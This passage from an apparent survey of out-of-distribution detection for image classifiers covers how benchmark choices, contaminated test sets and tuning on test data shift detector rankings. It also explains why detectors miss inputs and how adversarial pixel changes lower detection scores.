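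Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, plot near-OOD against far-OOD AUROC for all their ImageNet results and find the two roughly proportional. Both descriptions can be right, because their collection includes some very weak detectors, such as RankFeat (51.0% near, 53.9% far), and a few detectors that do badly on both are enough to create an upward trend. The trend helps separate bad detectors from decent ones but isn't much use for choosing among the decent ones.

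The group averages also hide changes in ranking within the groups. Nearest neighbours ranks third in the far column only because of Textures, where it scores 97.1%. Its average over iNaturalist and OpenImage-O alone is 86.7%, about the same as the 86.6% for maximum softmax probability. In the near group, it scores 17 points higher on NINCO than on SSB-hard.

Adding the changed conditions of the full-spectrum test also reverses the order of four of the detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested. Between the standard near-OOD test and the full-spectrum version, maximum softmax probability falls from 76.0% to 60.8%, SHE (which compares an input's features with a stored template for each class) from 73.8% to 61.2%, GradNorm from 73.0% to 62.7%, and MOS (which trains the classifier with a two-level hierarchy of classes) from 72.9% to 66.2%. MOS, which loses the least of the four, moves from last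 to first. Most of the detectors in the study lose more than ten points.

### Changing the ID data or the network

Changing the ID dataset can move a detector from one end of the ranking to the other. Averaged over all the OOD sets, ASH ranks last of the 13 detectors on CIFAR-10, with 77.4%, and first on ImageNet, with 88.7%. Nearest neighbours ranks first on CIFAR-10 and eleventh on ImageNet.

This comparison also changes the network, since the CIFAR-10 classifiers are ResNet-18s and the ImageNet classifier is a larger ResNet-50. Park and colleagues also ran 11 of the detectors on other ImageNet networks with the same test images, and the choice of network mattered just as much. ASH is the best of the 11 on a ResNeXt, with 88.9%, and the worst on a RegNet, with 78.2%. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues similarly found that ASH and ReAct lost much of their advantage on vision transformers, while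 relative Mahalanobis did better there than on ResNet-50.

A detector's rank also depends on the network, the in-distribution data and the out-of-distribution data it is tested with, but papers usually report the rank as a property of the detector alone.

### Test sets with the wrong images in them

Some test sets, unlike those discussed so far, are flawed. The most basic flaw is an OOD set that contains ID objects. Yang and colleagues removed 1,207 of Tiny ImageNet's 10,000 test images for the CIFAR-10 test because those images showed CIFAR-10 classes, and 2,502 for the CIFAR-100 test.

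A short calculation shows what such images do to the scores. Suppose that a share $c$ of the OOD set really consists of ID images, and that a detector is otherwise perfect. It scores the mislabelled images like any other ID images, so it ranks them above a random ID image half the time. The other OOD images always rank higher. The detector's AUROC is then

$$(1-c)\cdot 1 + c\cdot\tfrac12 = 1-\tfrac{c}{2}.$$

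With 12% of the images mislabelled, a perfect detector gets 94%, and with 25% it gets 87.5%. The best score in Park and colleagues' tables for CIFAR-100 against the cleaned Tiny ImageNet is 83.3%. A detector can only beat a perfect detector's score by flagging photographs of ID objects, for instance because they come from a different collection and look slightly different. Besides adding noise, contamination therefore favours detectors that react to a picture's source over those that react to its content.

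The problem is worse with ImageNet, because a random photograph is quite likely to contain an object from one of the thousand classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein responded in *In or Out?* (2023) with NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a set of images they selected by hand. It is much smaller than SSB-hard because they looked at every picture.

### Tuning on the test

Most detectors have settings, such as ODIN's temperature or the number of neighbours. According to Zhang and colleagues, several earlier papers, including Liang and colleagues' and Lee and colleagues', chose these settings using the same ID and OOD images that they then tested on. The reported score is then the best the detector could do on that OOD set with settings tuned to it, but in deployment nobody has seen the OOD inputs in advance.

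Shafaei and colleagues proposed a protocol called OD-test that rules this out by using three datasets. To test maximum softmax probability with CIFAR-10 as the source, for example, the tester trains a classifier on CIFAR-10 and picks the threshold that best separates held-out CIFAR-10 images from one outlier dataset, such as MNIST. The tester then measures how accurately the same threshold separates new CIFAR-10 images from a third dataset that wasn't used to choose it, such as CIFAR-100. Source images and outliers have equal weight, so guessing gets 50%. Shafaei and colleagues averaged each method's accuracy over the possible combinations of three datasets, 308 per method.

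The OD-test evaluation also included a plain binary classifier, trained to tell the source images from one set of outliers. This classifier does well in a two-dataset test because it has learned the same distinction that the test measures. OD-test reveals its weakness because the outliers change between training and testing.

Shafaei and colleagues concluded that the detectors of the time approached random guessing as images became larger and more realistic. This is no longer true of the strongest detectors in the table above, which do far better than guessing on full-sized ImageNet photographs. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, though, because OD-test's accuracy requires a threshold and AUROC doesn't. The principle that tuning data and test data should be different still holds.

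OpenOOD v1.5 applies the principle less strictly. The OOD images for tuning share no classes with the OOD test images, but they come from the same datasets. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues tune on 1,000 images from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet and test on its other classes, as well as on other datasets. For ImageNet, they tune on 1,763 images from OpenImage-O and test on the rest of it. A setting that suits the look of one dataset can therefore still have an advantage in testing.

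Park and colleagues' own detector, FOLD, shows how useful such images can be. It measures how sharply the energy curves around an input's feature vector, because the curve is usually sharper for OOD inputs. Before measuring, FOLD divides the feature vector by its length raised to a power $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, it scores 92.5% on CIFAR-10 but only 62.2% on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, where a smaller $\alpha$ raises the score to 88.7%.

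The strongest version, which also uses ReAct's cap on activations, averages 87.9% over four ID datasets, 1.6 points above ReAct alone, the best of the earlier detectors. For this headline result, Park and colleagues chose $\alpha$ using the OOD tuning images. They also propose choosing $\alpha$ from ID images alone, by deleting the logit of the correct class and treating the result as an imitation OOD input. With $\alpha$ chosen this way, the same version averages 86.2%, no better than ReAct's 86.3%.

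The comparison with ReAct was still fair under the benchmark's rules, which let every detector tune on the same OOD images. Park and colleagues say that the two ways of choosing $\alpha$ perform comparably, and the results on CIFAR-10 are identical. But on ImageNet, the version with ReAct's cap drops from 88.0% to 83.9%. An engineer who has no OOD images to tune on should expect the lower number.

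The same problem is worse when detectors are trained on OOD images. Some methods train the classifier to be unsure about a collection of outliers. In the first version of OpenOOD, according to Zhang and colleagues, the classes of these outliers overlapped with those of the OOD test images, which turned detection into supervised classification. For v1.5 they built a cleaner set of outliers from 597 ImageNet classes that appear in none of the OOD test sets. With this set, Outlier Exposure gets 88.3% on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, seven points more than the best method that trains without outliers. On far-OOD inputs it gets 81.4%, less than nearest neighbours, which uses no training outliers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the near-OOD result to the similarity between the training outliers and Tiny ImageNet, which remains even though their classes don't overlap.

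### Test sets that give the answer away

MNIST images are grey and CIFAR-10 images are nearly all in colour. A detector that only checked for colour would separate the two datasets almost perfectly, but it would be useless for separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, whose images are also mostly in colour. A more complicated detector can depend on equally superficial differences without its designer noticing.

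Real test sets have had this fault. Liang and colleagues' paper introduced resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and of LSUN, a collection of scenes, which later papers used as OOD sets. Zhang and colleagues left them out of v1.5 because the images contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial, so a detector can score highly by picking up traces of the image processing. Even without those traces, collections assembled separately will differ in compression, framing or colour balance. Near-OOD sets from the same source as the ID data, such as CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10, are a better remedy because their images differ from the ID images in little besides the objects shown.

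It's hard to say how much of a typical far-OOD score comes from such differences. Zhang and colleagues describe the far-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 as differing from the ID images in both meaning and low-level statistics, so a detector could get a high far-OOD score by responding to either.

### Medical images and a lunar lander

Benchmarks built from everyday photographs leave out most of what goes wrong in a particular application. *OpenMIBOOD* divides medical test images into three groups (changed conditions, near-OOD and far-OOD), and its main finding was that results from natural photographs did not carry over to medical images.

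*OOD-RL-Bench* moves further from photographs by testing detectors on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. The detectors monitor the agent's position, speed, tilt and actions over an episode of up to 500 steps. The experimenters fit eight detectors to 30 normal episodes, then test them on 20 episodes for each of nine faults, with the fault starting a third of the way through. They add some faults after the flight by corrupting the recorded sensor readings. Other faults, such as an engine that keeps repeating one command, have to be introduced during the flight because the agent reacts to them and changes its path.

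In the lander tests, the type of fault determines which detector ranks first and whether any detector is useful. For noisy sensors, the best detector computes summary statistics over a moving window and has an AUROC of 0.999. For a stuck engine, the best is a density estimate of the lander's state, with 0.919. For a fault that changes the lander's motion only when the main engine fires, the best is PEDM, which predicts the next state from the current state and action and scores the prediction error. Its AUROC is only 0.636, where 0.5 is chance.

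Experimenters also choose how strong to make the fault. When they scaled up the lander's movements at every step, PEDM's AUROC rose from 0.608 at the weakest setting to 0.927 at the strongest. The curators of photographic benchmarks make the same choice in advance, so it is harder to notice.

*OOD-RL-Bench* has a similar giveaway, because the score of its Lyapunov detector tends to rise as a flight goes on. The detector, which measures how quickly similar flights drift apart, averaged 0.901 when the experimenters compared its scores after the start of the fault with those before. It still averaged 0.812 when they ran the same comparison on flights with no fault. When they compared faulty flights with normal flights at the same time step, its average fell to the 0.539 mentioned earlier, close to chance.

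A time-series benchmark can also measure how late an alarm comes, which a set of unrelated photographs cannot. PEDM has the highest average AUROC of the eight detectors, 0.874, but with its own alarm threshold it takes 272 steps on average to raise an alarm, out of the 334 that remain after the fault begins. The moving-window detector has a slightly lower AUROC, 0.839, but takes 49 steps. For a lander, the difference in delay surely matters more than the difference in AUROC.

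All of these results come from one simulated environment and one trained agent, so the detectors that ranked highest may not do so on other systems. The experimenters present the numbers as a demonstration of the framework.

### What a fixed benchmark is good for

Fixed test sets are needed because when researchers pick their own OOD sets, nobody can tell whether a detector scored well because it is better or because the data happened to suit it. Yang and colleagues complain that some researchers reported results only on datasets where their method did well. Zhang and colleagues charted the test settings of more than 100 papers from major conferences and found no consistent pattern, even after the first OpenOOD came out. The evidence against a single ranking also depends on fixed benchmarks. ASH's move from last place to first is visible only because somebody ran the same 13 detectors on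 the same images.

The drawback of a fixed list is narrow coverage. For ImageNet, v1.5 has five OOD sets, and detector designers know in advance which ones they are. Zhang and colleagues suspect that near-OOD scores have improved more slowly than far-OOD scores partly because earlier researchers designed their methods around far-OOD sets. If so, a fixed list also influences how detectors are designed, and inputs outside it get little attention.

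Comparability seems a decisive reason to use the benchmark in a research paper, whose readers want to know whether a new idea beats the old ones under equal conditions. It matters much less to an engineer who needs one detector for one traffic-sign classifier. Even using the benchmark to rule out the worst candidates is risky, because rankings can change with the network. The plain Mahalanobis detector ranks last of 13 on ResNet-50, with 66.7%, but on RegNet, with the same test images, it scores 88.3%, slightly above maximum softmax probability. The engineer has to repeat the comparison with the car's own network, using foreign and snowy signs rather than textures and house numbers. That comparison will still cover only the inputs somebody thought to collect, so some testers generate or search for the missing ones.

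## Why do detectors miss some inputs and catch others?

Rankings change with the test set because different detectors miss different inputs. Papers tend to call the missed inputs "hard", but the word has three meanings, and an input can be hard in one sense and easy in another.

Some OOD inputs are hard to detect because they resemble the training data. A foreign road sign has much the same shape, colours and background as the signs in the training set, so its features may well be close to theirs. Near-OOD test sets consist mostly of such inputs.

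Other OOD inputs lie far from every training example but still fall inside the region that the detector accepts. Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues (2026) show a simple two-dimensional case in *phepy*, a software package for visual tests of detectors. Their training points lie along a wavy ring. A Mahalanobis detector fits a Gaussian to these points and puts its centre in the empty middle of the ring. On a perfect circle of radius $r$, each coordinate has variance $r^2/2$, so every training point gets a score of 2, while the centre gets 0, the lowest possible score, and is therefore rated more typical than any training point.

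"Hard" can also mean close to the border between two known classes. If mud makes it unclear whether a speed limit is 30 or 80, the classifier splits the probability between the two and the softmax score rises. Because the sign is ordinary, this is a false alarm. An OOD input near the same border also gets a high score, so a softmax detector catches it easily.

### What overlapping scores cost

A simple model shows how quickly detection fails as OOD inputs come to resemble the training data. Suppose the scores of ID inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of OOD inputs follow the same distribution shifted up by $d$. The difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score is then Gaussian with mean $d$ and variance 2. A threshold of 1.645 accepts 95% of ID inputs. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard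 Gaussian,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad \text{miss rate} = \Phi(1.645 - d).$$

| Distance $d$ | AUROC | OOD inputs missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 87% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 74% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 1% |

The detector misses more than a third of the OOD inputs despite an AUROC of 0.92. At $d = 0.5$ it misses 87%, compared with 95% if 5% of all inputs were flagged at random. Changing the threshold doesn't solve this, because catching 95% of these OOD inputs would mean flagging 87% of the ordinary ones.

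An overall score can hide such inputs, as it did for detector A. If 5% of the OOD inputs lie at $d = 0.5$ and the rest at $d = 4$, the AUROC is still 0.98, even though that 5% accounts for five sixths of the misses.

Real miss rates can be higher than the two-Gaussian model predicts. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, tested maximum softmax probability on a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN as the OOD set and got an AUROC of 0.850. Two Gaussians with that AUROC would give a miss rate of 57%, but the measured rate was 78%, probably because the classifier is unsure about some ordinary images, so accepting 95% of them requires a looser threshold.

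### Classifiers discard what they don't need

A classifier trained only on cats, trucks and airplanes may give dogs the same features as cats, because nothing in its training rewards it for telling the two apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on these three classes to 95% accuracy and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis detector got an AUROC of 0.537.

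No score computed from a network's features can distinguish two inputs with the same features. If a dog and a cat have the same feature vector, they get the same softmax probability and the same energy, because both scores are computed from the logits, which the network computes from that vector.

To measure how much information is missing from ImageNet networks' features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, then tested it on new images from the same two sources. This "oracle" had an unfair advantage because it was trained on OOD images, but it still could not cleanly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other classes. They call its remaining error irreducible, which seems slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier or one with access to earlier layers of the network might do better. However, using earlier layers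 does not guarantee better detection, since the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector had a near-OOD score of only 46.3 on CIFAR-100.

Detectors also fail when the features contain enough information to catch an input, because it isn't known in advance which features to use. Suppose a class has 512 independent features, each with variance 1. The Mahalanobis score of an ordinary input is then a sum of 512 squared deviations, with a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of 32. Suppose also that OOD inputs differ from ordinary ones in a single feature, by four standard deviations. A detector that used only that feature would get an AUROC above 0.99. But the difference raises the mean of the full Mahalanobis score by only 16, or half a standard deviation, so the AUROC is about 0.64, as in the top row of the table.

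Li and colleagues found the same effect in real networks. Using both ID and OOD features, they kept only a limited number of the main directions of variation and chose the number that gave the best Mahalanobis score. This raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the useful directions depend on the OOD set. For one vision transformer, the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. A designer without OOD examples therefore cannot know which directions to keep.

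### Confidence far from the training data

A softmax detector can miss even inputs that look nothing like the training data. Most image networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Hein and colleagues proved that moving an input far enough from the origin in almost any direction makes a ReLU classifier arbitrarily close to 100% confident.

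The proof follows an input $x$ as a growing factor $\alpha$ scales it up. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A straight line can't re-enter a convex region after leaving it, so the path of $\alpha x$ must eventually stay in one region for good. From there on, each logit has the form

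$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k,$$

with fixed $v_k$ and $a_k$. The logit with the steepest slope pulls away from the others, and its softmax probability approaches 1. For instance, suppose the logit for "yield" is $2\alpha + 1$ and the logit for "stop" is $1.5\alpha + 3$. At $\alpha = 4$ both equal 9, so each class gets 50%. At $\alpha = 20$ they are 41 and 33, and "yield" gets 99.97%.

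The theorem needs two conditions. No two classes may have the same $v_k$ in a region, which is a safe assumption for a trained network. The inputs must also be able to grow without limit, which images can't do because their pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment. They scaled up images of random noise until a CIFAR-10 classifier was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. After they cut the pixel values back to the valid range, the classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the pixel values end up at the maximum, so a typical image is a white square with coloured specks.

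Whether a detector accepts such an input depends on how the detector scores it. ODIN divides the logits by a fixed temperature, which only delays the rise in confidence. Energy falls as the largest logit grows, so the input looks more familiar. Mahalanobis distance should do better, because the features usually grow with the input and move away from the class centres. The nearest-neighbour detector scales each feature vector to length 1, so its score depends only on the vector's direction.

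Overconfidence far from the training data depends on the classifier's architecture. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples. Far from all of them, the logits approach zero, and each of $K$ classes gets a probability close to $1/K$. Adding a class can give ReLU networks some of the same protection. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that this class comes to dominate the original ones far from the training data. Neither design helps with the dogs, whose features are in the middle of the training data.

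### Why simple images get high likelihoods

Generative models learn from the images, so they are less likely to discard the features that separate dogs from cats. Their likelihoods fail for a different reason. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested Glow, a generative model trained on CIFAR-10, on the house numbers of SVHN. The AUROC was 0.069, so Glow nearly always gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 images.

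Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, traced this to the simplicity of the images. Of the datasets they tested, a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave the highest likelihoods to images of a single colour and the lowest to random noise. When they averaged the noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels, the likelihood rose steadily. They also compressed the images losslessly, as PNG does, and found that the correlation between file size and likelihood was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. A detector that used only file size would have performed about the same as the generative model.

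A point can also have high density without being typical. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. In a standard Gaussian distribution with that many dimensions, the density is highest at the origin, but nearly all samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ from it. A likelihood detector would therefore rate the origin as the most ordinary point, even though it is far from almost every sample. An image of one flat colour may likewise have high density despite being atypical.

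One remedy is to flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tests this idea on batches of images and reports a case where it fails. A Glow model trained on photographs of celebrities' faces gave CIFAR images likelihoods closer to the expected value than those it gave held-out faces, so no threshold could reject the CIFAR images without also rejecting the faces.

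Serrà and colleagues instead correct for complexity. They convert the likelihood to bits per dimension and subtract the compressed size $L(x)$ in the same units:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x).$$

In their set-up, this correction raised Glow's AUROC on SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. On CIFAR-100, whose images are about as complex as CIFAR-10's, the AUROC was only 0.736 with Glow and 0.535 with another generative model. The correction also fails when the model is trained on SVHN and CIFAR-10 is the OOD set. *Likelihood Regret* (2020) reports an AUROC of 0.518 for Glow in that case. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, a Glow model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 higher likelihoods than SVHN, so the correction may have worsened detection in a case that plain likelihood handled tolerably well.

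### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that all these failures occur because the detectors don't measure the probability that an input came from a different source. Softmax probability and energy measure the classifier's confidence in the label, while Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores measure how far the input's features are from those of the training set. The researchers see no easy fix for this mismatch.

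Detectors based on the logits can mistake a familiar input for an unfamiliar one when it fits several known classes. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one of the thousand classes, such as a desk with a laptop and a mug, so several labels are correct and the classifier is rightly unsure. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the detectors had an AUROC of around 0.6. Detectors can also make the opposite mistake, because a classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar input. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks with the same confidence it had for real trucks.

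Bayesian methods and ensembles try to separate uncertainty due to ambiguous labels from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little training data to tell which model is right. Epistemic uncertainty seems closer to what an OOD detector needs, but it shrinks as ID training data grows, even though OOD inputs can still occur. Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian last layer on three classes and found that detection got worse with more training data.

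Likelihood has a similar mismatch, even in one dimension. Suppose ID inputs are Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD inputs are Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the ID data ranks inputs by their distance from 0. Its AUROC is 0.855, because it also flags large negative inputs, which are almost all ID. A model wrongly centred far out on the negative side ranks inputs from lowest to highest and gets 0.921, the best possible AUROC. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in ImageNet features, where a Gaussian model got better at detecting ImageNet-OOD when they deliberately made it fit the ID features less well.

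The diagnosis is convincing, but a score that measures the wrong quantity can still be useful if it usually rises and falls with the right one. ASH, for example, reaches a far-OOD AUROC of 95.7% on ImageNet. It is also unclear what the right method would be. Li and colleagues want methods that at least aim to estimate the probability that an input is OOD. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the same likelihood ratio that gives the highest AUROC, and computing the ratio requires knowing how probable the input is under the OOD source. Nobody knows this in advance, so any estimate needs an assumption about what the OOD inputs are like.

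They acknowledge that the definition is up to the user. In one example, the training data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns the frequency of each breed could rate every dog as 100 times more unusual than any cat. Those ratings wouldn't help someone who wants to detect other animals, though they might suit someone looking for rare breeds.

### The limits of learning from ordinary data alone

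Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that, in several settings, OOD detection cannot be learned without seeing OOD examples. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), covers both classification error and AUROC.

The setting pairs an ID source with an OOD source and calls the pair, together with the proportion in which they are mixed, a domain $D$. An algorithm $A$ gets a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled ID examples and returns a scoring function. Detection is learnable for a collection of domains if a single algorithm approaches the best available AUROC on every one of them as $n$ grows:

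$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[\sup_{r}\mathrm{AUROC}(r; D) - \mathrm{AUROC}(A(S); D)\Big] \le \varepsilon(n), \qquad \varepsilon(n) \to 0,$$

where $r$ ranges over the scoring functions that the algorithm may return. The same $\varepsilon(n)$ has to work for the whole collection.

If the collection contains every possible domain, detection is not learnable, because the ID and OOD sources can overlap. Suppose half the ordinary traffic signs are red and half are blue, and the OOD signs are either all red or all blue and look just like ordinary signs of that colour. If we knew the OOD signs were red, we could score red signs higher than blue ones and get an AUROC of 0.75, and likewise for blue. But an equal mixture of the two OOD sources is identical to the ordinary signs, so every detector gets an AUROC of 0.5 on that mixture. A detector's AUROCs for red and blue must therefore average 0.5, so at least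 one of them is 0.25 or more below what we could get if we knew the colour. More ordinary signs don't help, because they don't show which colour the OOD signs will be.

Detection can be unlearnable even when the sources don't overlap. Fang and colleagues showed that, for detectors built from fully connected networks, detection on non-overlapping sources is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. The set of digital images is formally finite, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images of CIFAR-10's size, and the definition of learnability doesn't limit how many examples learning may take. They also showed that detection is learnable under narrower assumptions, including for images whose classes and style clearly differ from those of the training data. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

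Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find this view too pessimistic, because several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability. Uniform learnability requires one guarantee for all cases, while the weaker, non-uniform version lets the number of examples needed differ from case to case. The case of the red and blue signs remains unlearnable under either definition, because no number of ordinary examples is enough.

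The theorems show that success depends on an assumption about the OOD inputs, whether or not the designer states it. Large pretrained models and training on outliers are two ways to bring in more information. Because the theorems concern algorithms that must handle a whole collection of OOD sources, they don't predict how a given detector will do on foreign road signs.

### Do larger pretrained models solve it?

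A network trained on a wider range of images should keep more features, including some that separate new objects from old ones. Li and colleagues tested this with models up to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large vision transformer pretrained without labels on internet-scale data. The table shows the FPR95 of two detectors on ImageNet-OOD.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-G/14 DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 77% | 56% |
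| Largest logit | 80% | 45% |

The larger model clearly helps, but a monitor that accepts 45% of unknown objects is still poor. The oracle classifier's error on the larger model's features was above 5%, and the best of six detectors did much worse. Choosing the Mahalanobis features with knowledge of the OOD set closed much of that gap. So the larger model keeps most of the necessary information, and the bigger obstacle is selecting the right features without knowing the OOD set.

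Results for pretrained models can also look better than they should if the "unknown" objects were in the pretraining data. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found a sudden jump in AUROC on ImageNet-OOD among those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the dataset from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images. The classes were new to the final ImageNet classifier, but the network had already learned from similar images. This helps if the car will meet objects from the pretraining data, but the high score is weak evidence of how well the detector handles other objects.

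### Does training on outliers solve it?

Outlier exposure adds a second set of images, known to be OOD, to the classifier's training. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f(x'), u)\big],$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, $y$ is the correct label and $u$ gives every class the same probability. The first term trains the classifier as usual, and the second pushes it to be unsure about the outliers. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance.

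The method works best when the training outliers resemble the OOD inputs that arrive later, as the near-OOD gain on CIFAR-100 suggested. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from the 597 ImageNet classes that Zhang and colleagues had used. Detection improved on most of the OOD sets but not on MNIST, whose grey digits look nothing like ImageNet photographs.

Training a detector on outliers that are easy to make, such as noise, can fail to improve its detection of inputs that resemble the normal data. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure about artificial noise. Its AUROC rose from 0.827 to 1.000 on noise and from 0.850 to 0.978 on SVHN, but fell from 0.856 to 0.850 on CIFAR-100, whose images resemble those in CIFAR-10.

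Giving outliers their own class has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outlier class. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD because they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Outlier exposure can also make the classifier less accurate. In Li and colleagues' test, accuracy fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and it fell by more than 10% on familiar classes under changed conditions. A car's classifier trained this way might be better at rejecting cats but worse at recognizing a stop sign in the snow.

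Some methods generate outliers from the training data to try to cover every direction at once. A standard classifier divides the entire input space among its known classes, so each class extends far beyond its training examples. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) surrounds the data with artificial outliers just outside its edge and trains an additional class on them. With MNIST digits as the ID data and handwritten letters as the OOD set, this detector missed 1.6% of the letters, while ODIN missed 25.7%. This is impressive for inputs that resemble the training data, but the only ID datasets were MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contain small greyscale images. Surrounding the data is much harder with full-sized photographs.

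The generator must also account for where the data end. Krumbiegel and colleagues point out that if a space is entirely in-distribution, a generator would still produce "outliers" there, all wrongly labelled. They therefore give artificial outliers less weight where ordinary data are common. On a set of atmospheric measurements, this made the detector's confidence values more accurate but slightly lowered its AUROC. Their OOD test data were random Gaussian inputs, though, so the result is little evidence of how the detector would handle inputs that closely resemble the measurements.

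## What does a deliberate search for missed inputs find?

A set of cat photographs will never contain every combination of fur colour, eye colour and pose, and a traffic-sign monitor could miss a combination that nobody photographed. A tester can search for such misses by defining a set of allowed variations for each OOD image and looking for the one that the detector scores as most normal.

Write $V(o)$ for the allowed variations of an OOD input $o$. The worst-case AUROC replaces each OOD score with the lowest score in its set:

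$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{worst}} = P\Big(\min_{x \in V(O)} s(x) > s(I)\Big),$$

with ties counting one half as before. In the earlier example, the ID inputs scored 1, 2, 3 and 4, the OOD inputs scored 2.5, 5, 6 and 7, and the AUROC was 0.875. If a search lowers each OOD score by 2.2, only 9 of the 16 pairs are still in the right order, and the AUROC falls to 0.56.

A worst-case AUROC of 0.5 is better than chance. A detector that assigned random scores would have a worst-case AUROC close to 0, because the search keeps the lowest-scoring of the many inputs it tries.

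The variations must also stay out-of-distribution, or the search will count correct answers as misses. A house number turned on its side is still not one of CIFAR-10's cats or trucks. Foreign road signs would need more care, since a change of colour might turn one into a sign from the training set.

### Changes too small to see

Testers usually let each pixel value change by at most a small amount $\epsilon$. On a scale from 0 to 1, $\epsilon = 0.01$ is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps, which is hardly visible. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and small changes add up if they all push the score the same way. Suppose the score were a weighted sum of the pixel values with every weight equal to 1 or −1. Changes of 0.01 with random signs would mostly cancel and move the score by about 0.55, while changes with signs chosen to match the weights would move it by about 31. A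 tester with access to the network's gradients can work out which sign to use for each value.

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) tested classifiers this way with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. A classifier trained with Outlier Exposure had an ordinary AUROC of 92.4% against CIFAR-100, which fell to 11.0% after a search with $\epsilon = 0.01$. In one example, the classifier rightly had low confidence on a photograph of a chimpanzee until the search changed the pixels slightly.

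Newer detectors fail in the same way. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) reports attacks on several detectors on CIFAR-10, with results averaged over six OOD sets. Changes of up to 8 brightness steps lowered the AUROC of maximum softmax probability to 3.8% and that of energy to 3.2%. The AUROC of fDBD, a more recent detector that estimates how far an input lies from the boundaries between classes, fell to 17.9%.

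Stoica and colleagues' method, ROSS, adds random noise to 25 copies of the input and takes the median of their scores. If the input looks familiar, ROSS also adds a bonus when the 25 scores agree closely, because the scores of OOD inputs tend to fluctuate more under noise. Applied to fDBD, ROSS raised the AUROC under attack from 17.9% to 58.8%. The attacks followed the gradient of the original score, without the noise and the median, so an attack designed for ROSS might lower the AUROC further. Stoica and colleagues treat such attacks separately.

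An attacker can also cause false alarms by making ordinary inputs look unusual. In *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of how out-of-distribution detection overlaps with adversarial robustness, Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) distinguish attacks that aim for misses or false alarms from attacks on the classifier, which try to change the label. A defence against one kind of attack can be weak against another. PRO, an earlier method that perturbs each input to lower the classifier's confidence before scoring it, had an AUROC of 54.1% with fDBD when the attack aimed for false alarms, but 19.6% when it aimed for misses.

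Detectors that combine several signals may be harder to fool. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines energy with a score for how close the input is to a class boundary and a score for how consistent the network's response is when the image is transformed. On four ImageNet-scale networks, the combination had a better average AUROC under adversarial changes than 15 other detectors. The test was non-adaptive, meaning that the changes weren't tailored to the detector, so it gives little evidence about an attacker who knows all three signals.

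### Rotated, recoloured and generated images

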